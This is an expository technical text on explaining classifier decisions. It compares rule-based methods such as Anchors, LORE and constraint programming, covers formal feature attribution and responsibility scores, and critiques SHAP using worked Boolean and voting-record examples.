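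Anchors starts with the empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the best few candidates at each stage (a beam search). It estimates each candidate's precision by querying the black box on random variants of the instance that fit the rule, and uses a bandit algorithm to choose which candidates need more samples.

For κ and the instance (1, 0, 0), which has class 0, the precisions are easy to calculate if all inputs are equally likely:

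| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 37.5% | 100% |
| x₁ = 1 | 25% | 50% |
| x₂ = 0 | 50% | 50% |
| x₃ = 0 | 75% | 50% |
| x₃ = 0, x₁ = 1 | 50% | 25% |
| x₃ = 0, x₂ = 0 | 100% | 25% |

With a threshold of 95%, the search starts from the empty rule and adds x₃ = 0 and then x₂ = 0. Together these conditions form the sufficient reason. With a threshold of 70%, the search stops after adding x₃ = 0.

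The precision depends on how Anchors creates the variants. According to Guidotti and colleagues, it creates them the same way LIME does, so the rule describes inputs of that kind and not every possible input. This is why a solver could refute so many of its explanations in the tests described earlier. They also say that Anchors needs numerical features to be divided into fixed ranges and has no clear extension to counterfactuals.

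Anchors was also compared with LORE. The rules of both methods had similar precision, but LORE's had higher coverage. Each method was run ten times on the same instance to measure how much the sets of features in its rules overlapped, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets. For support vector machines on the credit data, the average overlap was 0.82 for LORE and 0.32 for Anchors, but on the reoffending data it was almost the same (0.71 and 0.70). The two methods can also give quite different reasons for the same decision. For one applicant, LORE's rule included the amount of credit, housing, other debtors and credit history, while Anchors' rule included only credit history and the duration of the loan.

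*Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) uses counterfactuals to compute rules. It describes rules as much harder to find than counterfactuals, for which efficient tools already exist. The hitting-set duality shows why this can help. To test a proposed rule, one can fix its features and search for a counterfactual that changes only other features. If the search succeeds, the rule has an exception and needs at least one of the changed features. If it fails, the search may have missed an exception.

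### Rules from constraint programming

Anchors adds conditions step by step, so it can miss a better combination. Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming*, instead let a solver choose all the conditions at once. The user sets a maximum length k, for example five features, because people cannot keep many factors in mind. The aim is to find a set S of at most k features with the lowest error

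ε(S) = P(f(z) ≠ f(x) | z has the same values as x on S),

which is one minus the precision.

This probability is hard to minimize directly, so Koriche and colleagues turn the task into a learning problem. They treat a rule as a classifier that assigns the class of x to every input that fits the rule and the other class to every input that does not. Its loss is the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the black box. They query the black box on a random sample of inputs and use a constraint solver to find the rule of at most k features that makes the fewest mistakes on that sample.

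Loss and error are not the same thing, as the four-feature black box shows. For the instance (1, 1, 1, 1), all 16 rows and k = 2, three rules tie for the lowest loss:

| Rule for class 1 | Rows of class 0 that fit | Rows of class 1 that do not fit | Loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 | 0 | 3 | 3/16 | 0 |
| x₂ = 1, x₄ = 1 | 0 | 3 | 3/16 | 0 |
| x₂ = 1 | 2 | 1 | 3/16 | 1/4 |

The first two rows are the true sufficient reasons. The rule x₂ = 1 has two exceptions but offsets them by fitting more rows of class 1, and the loss does not favour rules without exceptions.

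Koriche and colleagues also tried a shorter encoding, called SAT, which counts only the rows of the other class. The solver looks for k features that hit as many of these rows as possible, so the result is a sample-based reason of limited length. In the example, the solver would return one of the true reasons instead of x₂ = 1.

### What the constraint method guarantees

For d features, the loss of the chosen rule is within ε of the lowest possible loss with probability at least 1 − δ if the sample contains at least

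(2/ε²) · (k ln d + ln(2/δ))

inputs. With 60 features, rules of up to five features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 4,800 queries. The number grows only with the logarithm of d, so 784 pixels would need about 7,400. With 1,000 queries and 60 features, the guarantee weakens to ε = 0.22.

Koriche and colleagues then derive that the average error over random instances is at most the lowest possible loss plus ε, but they stress that this bound need not hold for each instance. A rule that applies to few inputs can have a small loss even if most of those inputs are exceptions. The same effect also weakens the guarantee that a surrogate's fidelity gives for long sufficient reasons.

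The bound on the average appears to need a factor of two as well. Its proof treats the rule as the same for every instance, but each instance gets its own. One counterexample is the function x₁ ∧ x₂, with four equally likely inputs and k = 1. For the input 11, a best rule is x₁ = 1, which has a loss of 1/4 and an error of 1/2. For each of the other three inputs, the empty rule (always predict 0) has the lowest possible loss, 1/4, and an error of 1/4. The average error is 5/16, which is more than 1/4. For two classes, one can show that the average error is at most 2L if no rule has a loss above L.

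### How it compares with Anchors

Koriche and colleagues explained neural networks on 100 instances from each of 25 data sets, with up to five features per rule and a time limit of 60 seconds. They call the full encoding COP. The table gives the range of the averages for each data set.

| Method | Error | Data sets with a lower error than Anchors | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COP | 2% to 66% | 25 | 0.3 to 60 |
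| SAT | 3% to 69% | 24 | 0.03 to 36 |
| Anchors | 28% to 97% | – | under 1 |

COP had an error below 20% on 20 of the data sets. On the others, a rule with five features was probably too simple to describe the network. On 16 data sets, COP used almost the whole minute on average, so the solver often returned the best rule it had found so far without proving that no better one existed. The theoretical guarantee assumes that the solver finds the best rule.

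The errors for Anchors are surprisingly high, since the method aims for high precision and achieved at least 95% in the LORE experiments. Koriche and colleagues explain part of the gap by the fact that the class in an Anchors rule sometimes differed from the black box's prediction for the instance. The choice of test inputs probably matters too. The researchers divided numerical attributes into three ranges and measured the error on random settings of the resulting binary features. If each range is a separate feature, only three of the eight possible settings for an attribute place it in exactly one range. With 20 such attributes (60 features), only about three in a billion random inputs describe a possible case. The comparison may therefore be a poor guide to how the methods perform on real applicants.

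### The methods side by side

The table includes the point methods from the comparison with conjunctive counterfactuals. LORE's query count follows from its ten rounds of about 1,000 candidates each.

| Method | Queries to the black box | Surrogate | Explanations | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTERYX | about 200 per digit image | random forest | all sufficient reasons and counterfactuals | exact for the forest |
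| Sample-based explanations | one per row, none for rows with known labels | none | all sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations | exact for the sample; with black-box labels, each contrastive explanation comes with an input that the black box puts in another class |
| Surrogate tree of Amgoud and colleagues | one per row, none for rows with known labels | decision tree that fits the whole sample | sufficient reasons | exact for the tree, with no contradictions between instances |
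| LORE | about 10,000 | local decision tree | one rule and the shortest counterfactual rules | exact for the tree, but the rule may contain unnecessary conditions |
| Anchors | varies with the search | none | one rule | high estimated precision on random variants of the instance |
| Constraint programming (COP) | 1,000 in the experiments | none | one rule of limited length | low average error if some short rule has a low loss and the solver finds the best one |
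| DiCE, Growing Spheres, Wachter | varies with the search | none | single changed inputs | one query shows whether the change works |

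## How are scores computed from a set of symbolic explanations?

An image of one digit can have tens of thousands of counterfactuals, too many to read, so the third step of ASTERYX computes scores. Boumazouza and colleagues define three scores for explanations, which help a user pick out a few from the list, and three for features, which summarise the whole list.

In the table, E is either the list of the instance's sufficient reasons or the list of its counterfactuals. Each list gets its own scores.

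| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Parsimony of an explanation | 1 / number of features in it |
| Generality of an explanation | share of the neighbours that have the same prediction and the same explanation |
| Responsibility of an explanation | 1 / number of explanations in E |
| Involvement of a feature | share of the explanations in E that contain it |
| Generality of a feature | share of all the neighbours' distinct explanations that contain it |
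| Responsibility of a feature | 1 / average size of the explanations in E that contain it |

Boumazouza and colleagues offer these formulas as examples. A user could choose others with similar properties or average several scores into one.

### Scores for explanations

The voting example has three sufficient reasons. Parsimony is 1/2 for both {X₄ = 0, X₅ = 0} and {X₅ = 0, X₁₂ = 0}, and 1/3 for {X₄ = 0, X₉ = 1, X₁₂ = 0}.

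Generality ranks sufficient reasons in the same order as parsimony if every possible input counts as a neighbour. A reason with two binary features applies to a quarter of all inputs, and one with three features applies to an eighth. A smaller radius doesn't change the order, as long as the neighbourhood contains all the inputs within that radius. The two scores can give different orders only if the neighbours are a sample, such as real voting records, in which some combinations of votes are more common than others.

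For counterfactuals, generality adds more information, because whether flipping a set of features changes the prediction depends on the rest of the input. All four counterfactuals in the voting example flip two features, so they have the same parsimony. But {X₄, X₅} applies to 14.1% of all possible inputs, {X₅, X₉} to 3.9%, {X₄, X₁₂} to 3.1% and {X₅, X₁₂} to 1.6%.

An explanation's responsibility cannot rank the explanations of one instance, because they all get the same score, here 1/3 for each reason and 1/4 for each counterfactual. It is useful only for comparing instances. Boumazouza and colleagues therefore suggest a second version, the highest responsibility the explanation has for any neighbour. This does not rank the three reasons either. If X₁₂ flips, {X₄ = 0, X₅ = 0} is the only reason left. If X₄ flips, only {X₅ = 0, X₁₂ = 0} is left, and if X₅ flips, only the third reason is left.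 Each reason therefore gets the maximum score of 1 from a neighbour that differs in a single vote.

### Scores for features

The next table gives the involvement and responsibility of the four features that occur in the explanations. For example, X₄ occurs in one reason with two features and another with three. The average size of these reasons is 2.5, so the responsibility of X₄ is 2/5.

| Feature | Involvement (reasons) | Involvement (counterfactuals) | Responsibility (reasons) | Responsibility (counterfactuals) |
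|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₄, physician fee freeze | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 |
| X₅, El Salvador aid | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| X₉, MX missile | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| X₁₂, education spending | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 |

The vote on El Salvador is the single most important one only in the second and third columns. It is tied with two other votes in the first column and with all three in the last. The two lists contain the same information, since each determines the other, but counting the features in them gives different rankings.

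Boumazouza and colleagues also allow the minimum or maximum size in place of the average in the last formula. The minimum would make X₄ and X₁₂ tie with X₅ in the third column, while the maximum would lower them to 1/3, the same as X₉. Responsibility does not depend on how many explanations contain a feature, so a feature in a single explanation of size two ranks above a feature in a hundred explanations of size three.

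The generality of a feature depends on the neighbourhood as well. With a radius of 1, the neighbourhood consists of the instance and the 16 inputs that differ from it in one vote, and the forest classifies all of them as Democrats. Together they have eight distinct sufficient reasons, the three already mentioned and five more:

- X₅ = 0 and X₉ = 0
- X₅ = 0 and X₁₁ = 1
- X₄ = 0 and X₁₅ = 1
- X₄ = 0, X₉ = 1 and X₁₁ = 1
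- X₄ = 0, X₁₂ = 0 and X₁₄ = 0

X₄ now has the highest score, 5/8, followed by X₅ with 1/2, X₉ and X₁₂ with 3/8, X₁₁ with 1/4, and X₁₄ and X₁₅ with 1/8. X₁₁, X₁₄ and X₁₅ do not occur in any of the instance's own explanations.

None of these scores can be negative, so they do not show whether a feature value supported or opposed the prediction. For example, the member voted yes on the crime bill (X₁₄ = 1) and no on duty-free exports (X₁₅ = 0). In this forest, both values can only push the prediction toward Republican, but each has an involvement of 0, the same as the immigration vote, which the forest never uses.

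### What a time limit does to the scores

If the search for counterfactuals reaches its time limit, the scores are computed only from the explanations found by then. In the voting example, suppose the solver finds the counterfactuals in the order shown here. The table gives each feature's involvement at three points in the search.

| Counterfactuals found | X₄ | X₅ | X₉ | X₁₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
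| {X₄, X₁₂}, {X₅, X₁₂} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| also {X₅, X₉} | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| also {X₄, X₅} | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

After two counterfactuals, X₁₂ seems to matter most and X₉ not at all. The complete list puts X₅ first.

False reasons produced by an incomplete list of counterfactuals can also distort scores based on sufficient reasons. After three counterfactuals, the false reason {X₉ = 1, X₁₂ = 0}, if no one checks it, lowers the involvement of X₄ from 2/3 to 1/3 and raises the responsibility of X₉ from 1/3 to 1/2.

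Such errors may be large even in a long list, because a solver doesn't find explanations in random order, and those it finds one after another may be very similar. If the order were random, 10,000 explanations would usually give a feature's involvement to within about one percentage point.

### Formal feature attribution

Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, propose measuring a feature's importance by the share of sufficient reasons that contain it, which they call formal feature attribution (FFA). ASTERYX uses the same formula for involvement over sufficient reasons, but FFA applies it to an encoding of the model itself rather than of a surrogate.

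In one example, a small model predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. It predicts 50,000 dollars or less for a separated man with a bachelor's degree who works at most 40 hours a week. His education and working hours together are one sufficient reason for this prediction, and his education and marital status are the only other. Education appears in both reasons, so its FFA is 1. The other two features each appear in one of the two, so each has an FFA of 1/2.

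FFA gives a feature as much credit for appearing in a reason with ten features as in a reason with two. A weighted version divides that credit by the number of features in the reason, so the scores always add up to 1. In the voting example, this breaks the three-way tie, with X₅ getting 1/3, X₄ and X₁₂ 5/18 each, and X₉ 1/9. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, the two versions gave almost identical scores once they were put on the same scale.

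*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) links both versions to indices of voting power. A sufficient reason is like a minimal winning coalition, a group of voters that can secure a result but would fail if any one member left. FFA corresponds to the Holler–Packel index, which counts the minimal winning coalitions a voter belongs to. The weighted version corresponds to the Deegan–Packel index, which divides the credit for each coalition equally among its members.

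Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026) apply FFA to finite automata, simple machines that read a word letter by letter and accept or reject it, in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*. They call FFA an "unbiased" measure of influence because it takes all the sufficient reasons into account instead of picking one. But the scores still depend on the decision to count sufficient reasons rather than counterfactuals. One of their automata rejects the word "accc" but would accept "bccc", which changes the first letter, or "abcd", which changes the second and fourth. The sufficient reasons are the first letter together with either the second or the fourth, so the first letter has an FFA of 1 and the other two have 1/2. Counting counterfactuals instead gives all three letters 1/2.

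### Why FFA is hard to compute and how to approximate it

With a complete list of counterfactuals, one can read off how many of them contain a feature. The share of sufficient reasons that contain it is much harder to find. Yu, Farr and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution*, state that computing FFA from such a list is #P-hard, even if every counterfactual has only two features, as in the voting example. (#P is a class of problems that ask how many solutions there are, not just whether one exists.)

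A short argument shows why. Suppose there were one more feature, and flipping it together with any one of the four others were also a counterfactual. A sufficient reason that contains the new feature must also contain one of the three old reasons, to hit the old counterfactuals. A reason without the new feature must contain all four others. There are thus three reasons with the new feature and one without it, so its FFA is 3/4. In general, it is N/(N + 1) if there were N reasons before, so anyone who could compute FFA quickly could also count the sufficient reasons quickly, which is known to be #P-hard. (The published proof uses a different construction, which appears to miscount for some features, such as X₉ here, but the result holds.)

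In practice, one runs the search for a limited time and computes FFA from the reasons found. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey use a version of the MARCO algorithm that looks for counterfactuals and finds sufficient reasons along the way:

1. Propose a minimal set of features that hits every sufficient reason found so far.
2. Ask the solver whether changing only these features can alter the prediction. If it can, the set is a counterfactual.
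3. If it cannot, the values of all the other features suffice for the prediction. Delete the unnecessary ones, which leaves a new sufficient reason.

In the voting example, the first candidate is the empty set, which leads to the reason {X₅ = 0, X₁₂ = 0}. If the next candidates are {X₅} and {X₁₂}, they lead to the other two reasons, so the search finds all three reasons before the first counterfactual. A new reason cannot contain any feature of the failed candidate, so the reasons have to differ, which helps the approximation.

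Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey tested the method on boosted trees that classify images reduced to 10 by 10 pixels, for which they could also compute the exact FFA. The error in the table is the sum of the differences from the exact values across all 100 pixels. The rank agreement is Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed orders.

| Images | Error after 10 s | Error after 20 min | Rank agreement after 10 s | Rank agreement after 20 min |
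|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 3 | 5.74 | 2.67 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 4.16 | 1.01 | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| Chest X-rays | 5.37 | 1.64 | 0.58 | 0.92 |

After ten seconds, a pixel's score was off by about 0.05 on average, but the ranking was still far from exact. There were no exact values for images of 28 by 28 pixels, so shorter runs were compared with a two-hour run. The rank agreement was between 0.34 and 0.44 after ten seconds and between 0.87 and 0.92 after an hour. These figures may be too favourable, because the two-hour scores are approximations by the same method.

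MARCO can also search for sufficient reasons directly. Yu, Farr and colleagues compared this with searching for counterfactuals on 75 instances from image and text data sets. The direct search took 3,255 seconds on average to compute exact FFA, while the search for counterfactuals took 19,312 seconds. Early on, however, the search for counterfactuals gave better approximations despite having found fewer reasons, which they attribute to the greater diversity of those reasons. A time limit can therefore distort the scores even if the solver has found many explanations.

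The solution is to start with the search for counterfactuals and switch to the direct search later. The algorithm compares the sizes of the last 50 explanations of each kind and switches when the counterfactuals are clearly smaller than the reasons or have settled in size. This approach took 3,510 seconds on average, almost as fast as the direct search, and kept most of the early advantage.

### Responsibility as a measure of causes

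Boumazouza and colleagues also mention an earlier responsibility score, which Bertossi (2020), in *Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification*, adapted from the theory of actual causality. In that theory, a cause is fully responsible for an outcome if changing it alone would have changed the outcome. If k other changes have to come first, its responsibility is 1/(1 + k). These other changes, called a contingency set, must not alter the outcome on their own.

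With binary features, the score of a feature equals

1 / size of the smallest counterfactual that contains it,

or 0 if no counterfactual contains it. To see why, take the smallest such counterfactual C. Because C is minimal, flipping all its features except the one in question leaves the class unchanged, and flipping that one too changes it. The other features in C are therefore a contingency set with one feature fewer than C, which gives a score of 1/|C|.

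Bertossi (2020) considers only minimal counterfactuals. *Answer-Set Programs for Reasoning about Counterfactual Interventions and Responsibility Scores for Classification* (Bertossi and Reyes, 2021) uses the smallest contingency set without requiring the counterfactual to be minimal, which can give a different score. Suppose flipping a changes the class, flipping a and b does not, and flipping a, b and c does, while c has no effect in any other case. Then {a, b} is a contingency set for c, and c scores 1/3. But the only minimal counterfactual is {a}, so c scores 0 under the 2020 definition.

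When applied to counterfactuals, the responsibility formula in ASTERYX also gives Bertossi's score if one uses the minimum size instead of the average. In the voting example, all four features score 1/2. For the rejected word "accc", the first letter scores 1 and the second and fourth score 1/2.

The features with the highest score are exactly those in the shortest counterfactuals, so finding them does not require a complete list of counterfactuals. Other scores can be hard to determine. Bertossi proves that deciding whether a feature's score exceeds a given threshold can be NP-complete, even if the classifier is fast.

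### Programs that query the classifier

Bertossi computes counterfactuals and scores with answer-set programs. An answer-set program is a set of logical rules, and a solver finds its stable models, which are sets of facts that satisfy the rules and contain only facts the rules support. The program starts with the instance, changes one feature value at a time, and runs the classifier after each change until the class is different. Another rule discards attempts that never reach a different class, so each stable model describes one counterfactual.

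The program can contain the classifier or call it as an external function, for example in Python. An external call makes the method model-agnostic without a surrogate, and every counterfactual is correct for the black box because the black box itself has classified the changed input. But the solver cannot reason about a function it can only call. It has to try out changes, which is feasible for a few features but not for the 784 pixels of a digit image.

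Bertossi and Reyes give an example in which the classifier is part of the program. The classifier decides whether the weather is suitable for tennis, and it classifies a day with rain, high temperature, normal humidity and weak wind as suitable. The program finds ten counterfactuals. One changes only the humidity, from normal to high, so humidity has a responsibility of 1. Another changes the outlook to sunny and the wind to strong.

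Some of the ten models change more than necessary. One lowers the temperature to medium as well as changing the humidity and the wind, so the program reports a score of 1/3 for temperature in that model. By either definition, temperature should score 0, because changing the humidity is enough and a lower temperature makes this classifier more likely to output yes. Adding weak constraints, which work like soft clauses, makes the solver minimise the number of changes, and only the change in humidity remains.

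One line can add domain knowledge, for example that high temperatures never occur with strong wind in a certain region. A user can also ask what holds in at least one of the listed counterfactuals or in all of them. In the tennis example, the wind changes in some counterfactuals but not in all.

### Do the rankings help users?

Boumazouza and colleagues display feature scores for digit images as heatmaps that colour each pixel. They find these "simpler, clearer and easier to understand", but they compared them only with SHAP and did not test them with users. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey argue that FFA is easy to explain to non-experts because it is just a percentage of explanations, but their experiments measured only errors and rankings.

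## Why do these scores and SHAP rank features differently?

Boumazouza and colleagues compared feature involvement with SHAP on about 100 samples. The two methods' most important features coincided in 20% to 46% of cases. The paper does not specify how many top features it compared, whether involvement referred to sufficient reasons or counterfactuals, or whether SHAP explained the neural network or the forest. It is also unclear whether a "case" means a feature or a whole sample.

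The overlap between two rankings depends heavily on how many top features are compared. If two methods ranked the 784 pixels of a digit image at random, their top ten would have about 1% of pixels in common, their top 100 about 13% and their top 300 about 38%. An overlap of 20% would therefore be well above chance for the top ten but below chance for the top 300.

Some of the disagreement may come from errors, since SHAP scores are usually estimates and the forest only approximates the network. But the two methods can disagree even when both scores are exact and describe the same function.

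### Shapley values for the function of three variables

Let w(S) be the average prediction over all inputs that have the instance's values for the features in S. For m features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! · (w(S ∪ {i}) − w(S)),

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The difference at the end is the change in the average prediction when one learns feature i after the features in S. The fraction before it is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, it is 1/3 if S is empty, 1/6 if S contains one feature and 1/3 if S contains two.

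For example, the classifier κ = (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ x₃ assigns class 0 to the instance (1, 0, 0). If all eight inputs are equally likely, the average prediction before any feature is known is 5/8, because five of the inputs have class 1.

| Known features | none | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₁, x₂ | x₁, x₃ | x₂, x₃ | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction w | 5/8 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

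The next table shows how much each feature changes the average, depending on what one already knows.

| Feature | Nothing known (weight 1/3) | One other feature known (weight 1/6 each) | Both others known (weight 1/3) | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | +1/8 | 0 after x₂, +1/4 after x₃ | 0 | +1/12 |
| x₂ | −1/8 | −1/4 after x₁, −1/4 after x₃ | −1/2 | −7/24 |
| x₃ | −3/8 | −1/4 after x₁, −1/2 after x₂ | −1/2 | −5/12 |

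The three values add up to −5/8, which is the distance from the average of 5/8 to the prediction of 0.

The only sufficient reason for this prediction is {x₂ = 0, x₃ = 0}, so x₂ and x₃ have an involvement of 1 and x₁ has an involvement of 0. SHAP gives x₁ a positive score because x₁ = 1 makes class 1 more likely when x₂ is unknown, although x₁ no longer matters once x₂ is known to be 0. Shapley values include cases where only some of the instance's values are known, whereas involvement counts only minimal sets of values that settle the prediction, and the only such set here contains x₂ = 0. SHAP also ranks x₃ above x₂ because x₃ = 1 is enough for class 1, while x₂ = 1 also requires x₁ = 1.

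Shapley values also depend on how common each input is. Suppose x₃ equals 1 in only 10% of inputs, independently of the other two features, which stay evenly split. The scores are then about +0.12 for x₁, −0.36 for x₂ and −0.08 for x₃. By absolute value, x₁ now ranks above x₃, although the function, the instance and its sufficient reason are unchanged.

### The voting forest

The same thing happens in the voting example, even with all inputs equally likely. The forest predicts "Republican" for 28.1% of all possible inputs, so the scores for the instance, a Democrat, add up to −0.281. Votes that the table omits score 0 in both columns.

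| Feature | Exact Shapley value | Involvement in sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|
| X₅, El Salvador aid | −0.167 | 2/3 |
| X₄, physician fee freeze | −0.126 | 2/3 |
| X₁₂, education spending | −0.070 | 2/3 |
| X₁₁, synfuels corporation cutback | +0.040 | 0 |
| X₁₅, duty-free exports | +0.028 | 0 |
| X₁₄, crime | +0.019 | 0 |
| X₉, MX missile | −0.017 | 1/3 |
| X₁₆, South Africa exports | +0.012 | 0 |

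SHAP and involvement have the same top three features, so their agreement is 100% when the top three are compared, but it falls to 75% for the top four because SHAP ranks X₁₁ fourth and involvement ranks X₉ fourth. SHAP ranks X₉ below three votes that occur in no sufficient reason and no counterfactual.

Unlike involvement, SHAP also shows which votes favoured the prediction "Republican", namely the four with positive scores.

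### The case against SHAP

Kumar et al. (2020) described practical limitations of SHAP. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, object to its definition. They call a feature relevant if it occurs in at least one sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. They argue that a simple explanation does not need irrelevant features, so a good measure of importance should give them a score of 0 and give every relevant feature a nonzero score.

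One example in the paper is a function that returns x₂ if x₁ = 1 and x₃ if x₁ = 0. For the instance (1, 0, 1), the only sufficient reason is {x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0}. When x₁ = 1, the output does not depend on x₃, but the Shapley value of x₃ for this instance is +1/8 when all inputs are equally likely.

Huang and Marques-Silva say such problems are not at all uncommon. One can count them by hand for functions of two binary variables, of which 14 are not constant. Each of the 14 has four inputs, which makes 56 predictions to explain. One feature is irrelevant in 32 of these predictions, and in 16 of those 32 it still gets a nonzero score. For x₁ ∧ x₂ and the instance (1, 0), for example, the irrelevant x₁ scores +1/8 and the relevant x₂ scores −3/8.

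With two variables, the irrelevant feature never ranks above the relevant one, but in larger functions it can. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that this can happen in Boolean functions with arbitrarily many variables. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree with four features in which the irrelevant one has the largest absolute score.

A relevant feature can also score 0. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, show this with a model that outputs numbers:

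| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the instance (1, 1), x₁ = 1 alone guarantees the output 1, and the output can change only if x₁ changes. Learning x₁ first raises the average output from 3/4 to 1, but learning it after x₂ lowers the average from 5/4 to 1. These changes cancel, so x₁ has a SHAP score of 0, while x₂ has a score of 1/4. If the output 3/2 were 1/2 instead, x₁ would score 3/8 and x₂ would score 1/8, although x₁ alone would still determine whether the output is 1.

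Létoffé and colleagues also give examples with continuous functions of real-valued features. They conclude that researchers should reassess the most significant findings of the many publications that rely on SHAP.

SHAP's approximations add a second source of error. When Huang and Marques-Silva compared SHAP's scores with exact Shapley values, even the order of the features almost never matched.

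### Do the two methods answer different questions?

One defence is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things, so they need not agree. Boumazouza and colleagues say that symbolic and numerical explanations answer different questions. On this view, an overlap of 20% to 46% is not evidence that either method is wrong.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds to this defence by arguing that a score of 0 is bound to mislead people when the feature is crucial to the prediction. It also quotes an earlier justification of Shapley values, according to which feature values with an identical influence on the prediction receive equal contributions.

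The defence is right that a Shapley value of 0 means the changes in the average prediction cancel out, not that there were none. However, someone who sees a bar chart of SHAP scores will probably read a missing bar as "no influence", which is false in the two-feature example.

That example depends on treating all outputs other than 1 as equivalent. For a model that predicts amounts, the difference between −1/2 and 3/2 matters, and SHAP is supposed to reflect it. If the outputs are only class labels, one can instead apply SHAP to a function that returns 1 when the class is 1 and 0 otherwise. The scores are then 1/2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, as the critics would want. This change does not help with the voting forest, which already has only two classes.

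Relevance can also miss a feature's role. For κ and the instance (1, 0, 0), x₁ is irrelevant by definition and has an involvement of 0, even though the counterfactual that flips x₂ depends on x₁. The positive Shapley value of x₁ gives at least some indication of this dependence.

### Shapley values for sufficiency

According to *The Explanation Game* (2025), the flaws come solely from the choice of w, which game theorists call the characteristic function. The proposed replacement keeps the Shapley formula but sets

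w(S) = 1 if the instance's values for S suffice for the prediction, and w(S) = 0 otherwise.

A feature now gets credit whenever its value completes a sufficient set. For κ and the instance (1, 0, 0), x₂ and x₃ each score 1/2 and x₁ scores 0. In the example with numeric outputs, x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. Létoffé and colleagues call these corrected SHAP scores. They are 0 for exactly the irrelevant features and do not change when the classes are given different numbers.

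In the voting example, the corrected scores are 5/12 for X₅, 1/4 for X₄ and X₁₂, and 1/12 for X₉. This breaks the three-way tie in involvement in favour of the vote on El Salvador. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) also considers the Banzhaf index, which gives every set S the same weight. With the same w, the Banzhaf scores are 5/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, which give the same ranking.

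Corrected scores are never negative, because adding a feature to a sufficient set cannot make it insufficient. So, like involvement, they cannot show which votes favoured the other class.

These scores can also be harder to compute than SHAP scores. For some models, including binary decision trees, exact SHAP scores can be computed in polynomial time. But *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifiers. A score that is 0 exactly when a feature is irrelevant would decide this, so computing it is also NP-hard for those classes.

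Létoffé and colleagues therefore approximate the corrected scores with nuSHAP, a tool that draws random orders of the features and averages the changes in w. For complex models, it tests sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, as in the sample-based explanations described earlier. A feature with a score of 0 is then irrelevant on the sample but may still be relevant in the model.

### What is arbitrary about counting explanations?

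Counting explanations gives extra weight to redundant ones. Suppose a refusal has two sufficient reasons, {a, b} and {c, d}, so all four features have an involvement of 1/2. Now suppose the data set contains d ten times under different names, and c together with any one copy is sufficient. There are then 11 reasons, ten of which contain c. The involvement of a falls to 1/11 and that of c rises to 10/11, although the data set contains no new information about the applicant.

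The corrected Shapley values change less, from 1/4 for both features to about 0.17 for a and 0.58 for c. Ordinary SHAP scores can also change when a data set contains copies, particularly if the calculation treats the copies as independent.

Involvement also doesn't depend on how common the inputs are. In κ, the value x₃ = 0 has an involvement of 1 whether half of all applicants have it or nearly all do. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that impossible inputs can lengthen sufficient reasons, so these inputs also affect formal feature attribution (FFA), which is based on counts of those reasons.

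Giving all reasons equal weight in FFA is as much a choice as the input distribution in SHAP, even though Cuartas Granada and colleagues call FFA unbiased because it includes every reason.

### Experiments with FFA, SHAP and LIME

Yu and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP with FFA on boosted tree models with 25 trees of depth 3 per class. They used exact FFA as the standard for 11 tabular data sets and the small images, and the two-hour approximation for the full-size images. They also tested logistic regression models that predict whether a code change will introduce a defect. Computing exact FFA for these models took less than a second per instance.

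Unlike FFA scores, SHAP and LIME scores can be negative, so Yu and colleagues took their absolute values and rescaled them to between 0 and 1. The table shows the range of average rank agreement with FFA, again measured by Kendall's tau.

| Data | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 11 tabular data sets | −0.36 to 0.22 | −0.39 to 0.27 |
| Digits and chest X-rays, 10 × 10 pixels | −0.33 to −0.02 | 0.24 to 0.48 |
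| Digits and chest X-rays, 28 × 28 pixels | −0.80 to −0.66 | 0.24 to 0.42 |
| Software defects, 2 data sets | −0.08 to 0.05 | −0.13 to 0.00 |

On the tabular data, neither method agreed with FFA much better than a random order would. On the Adult income data, which have 12 features, both methods' scores differed from FFA's by about 0.37 per feature on average.

SHAP did better on images. On the two tasks with small digit images, its rank agreement was 0.47 and 0.48, slightly below the 0.52 and 0.49 that approximate FFA reached in ten seconds. SHAP took less than a second. On the small X-rays, SHAP's rank agreement was 0.24, compared with 0.58 for approximate FFA.

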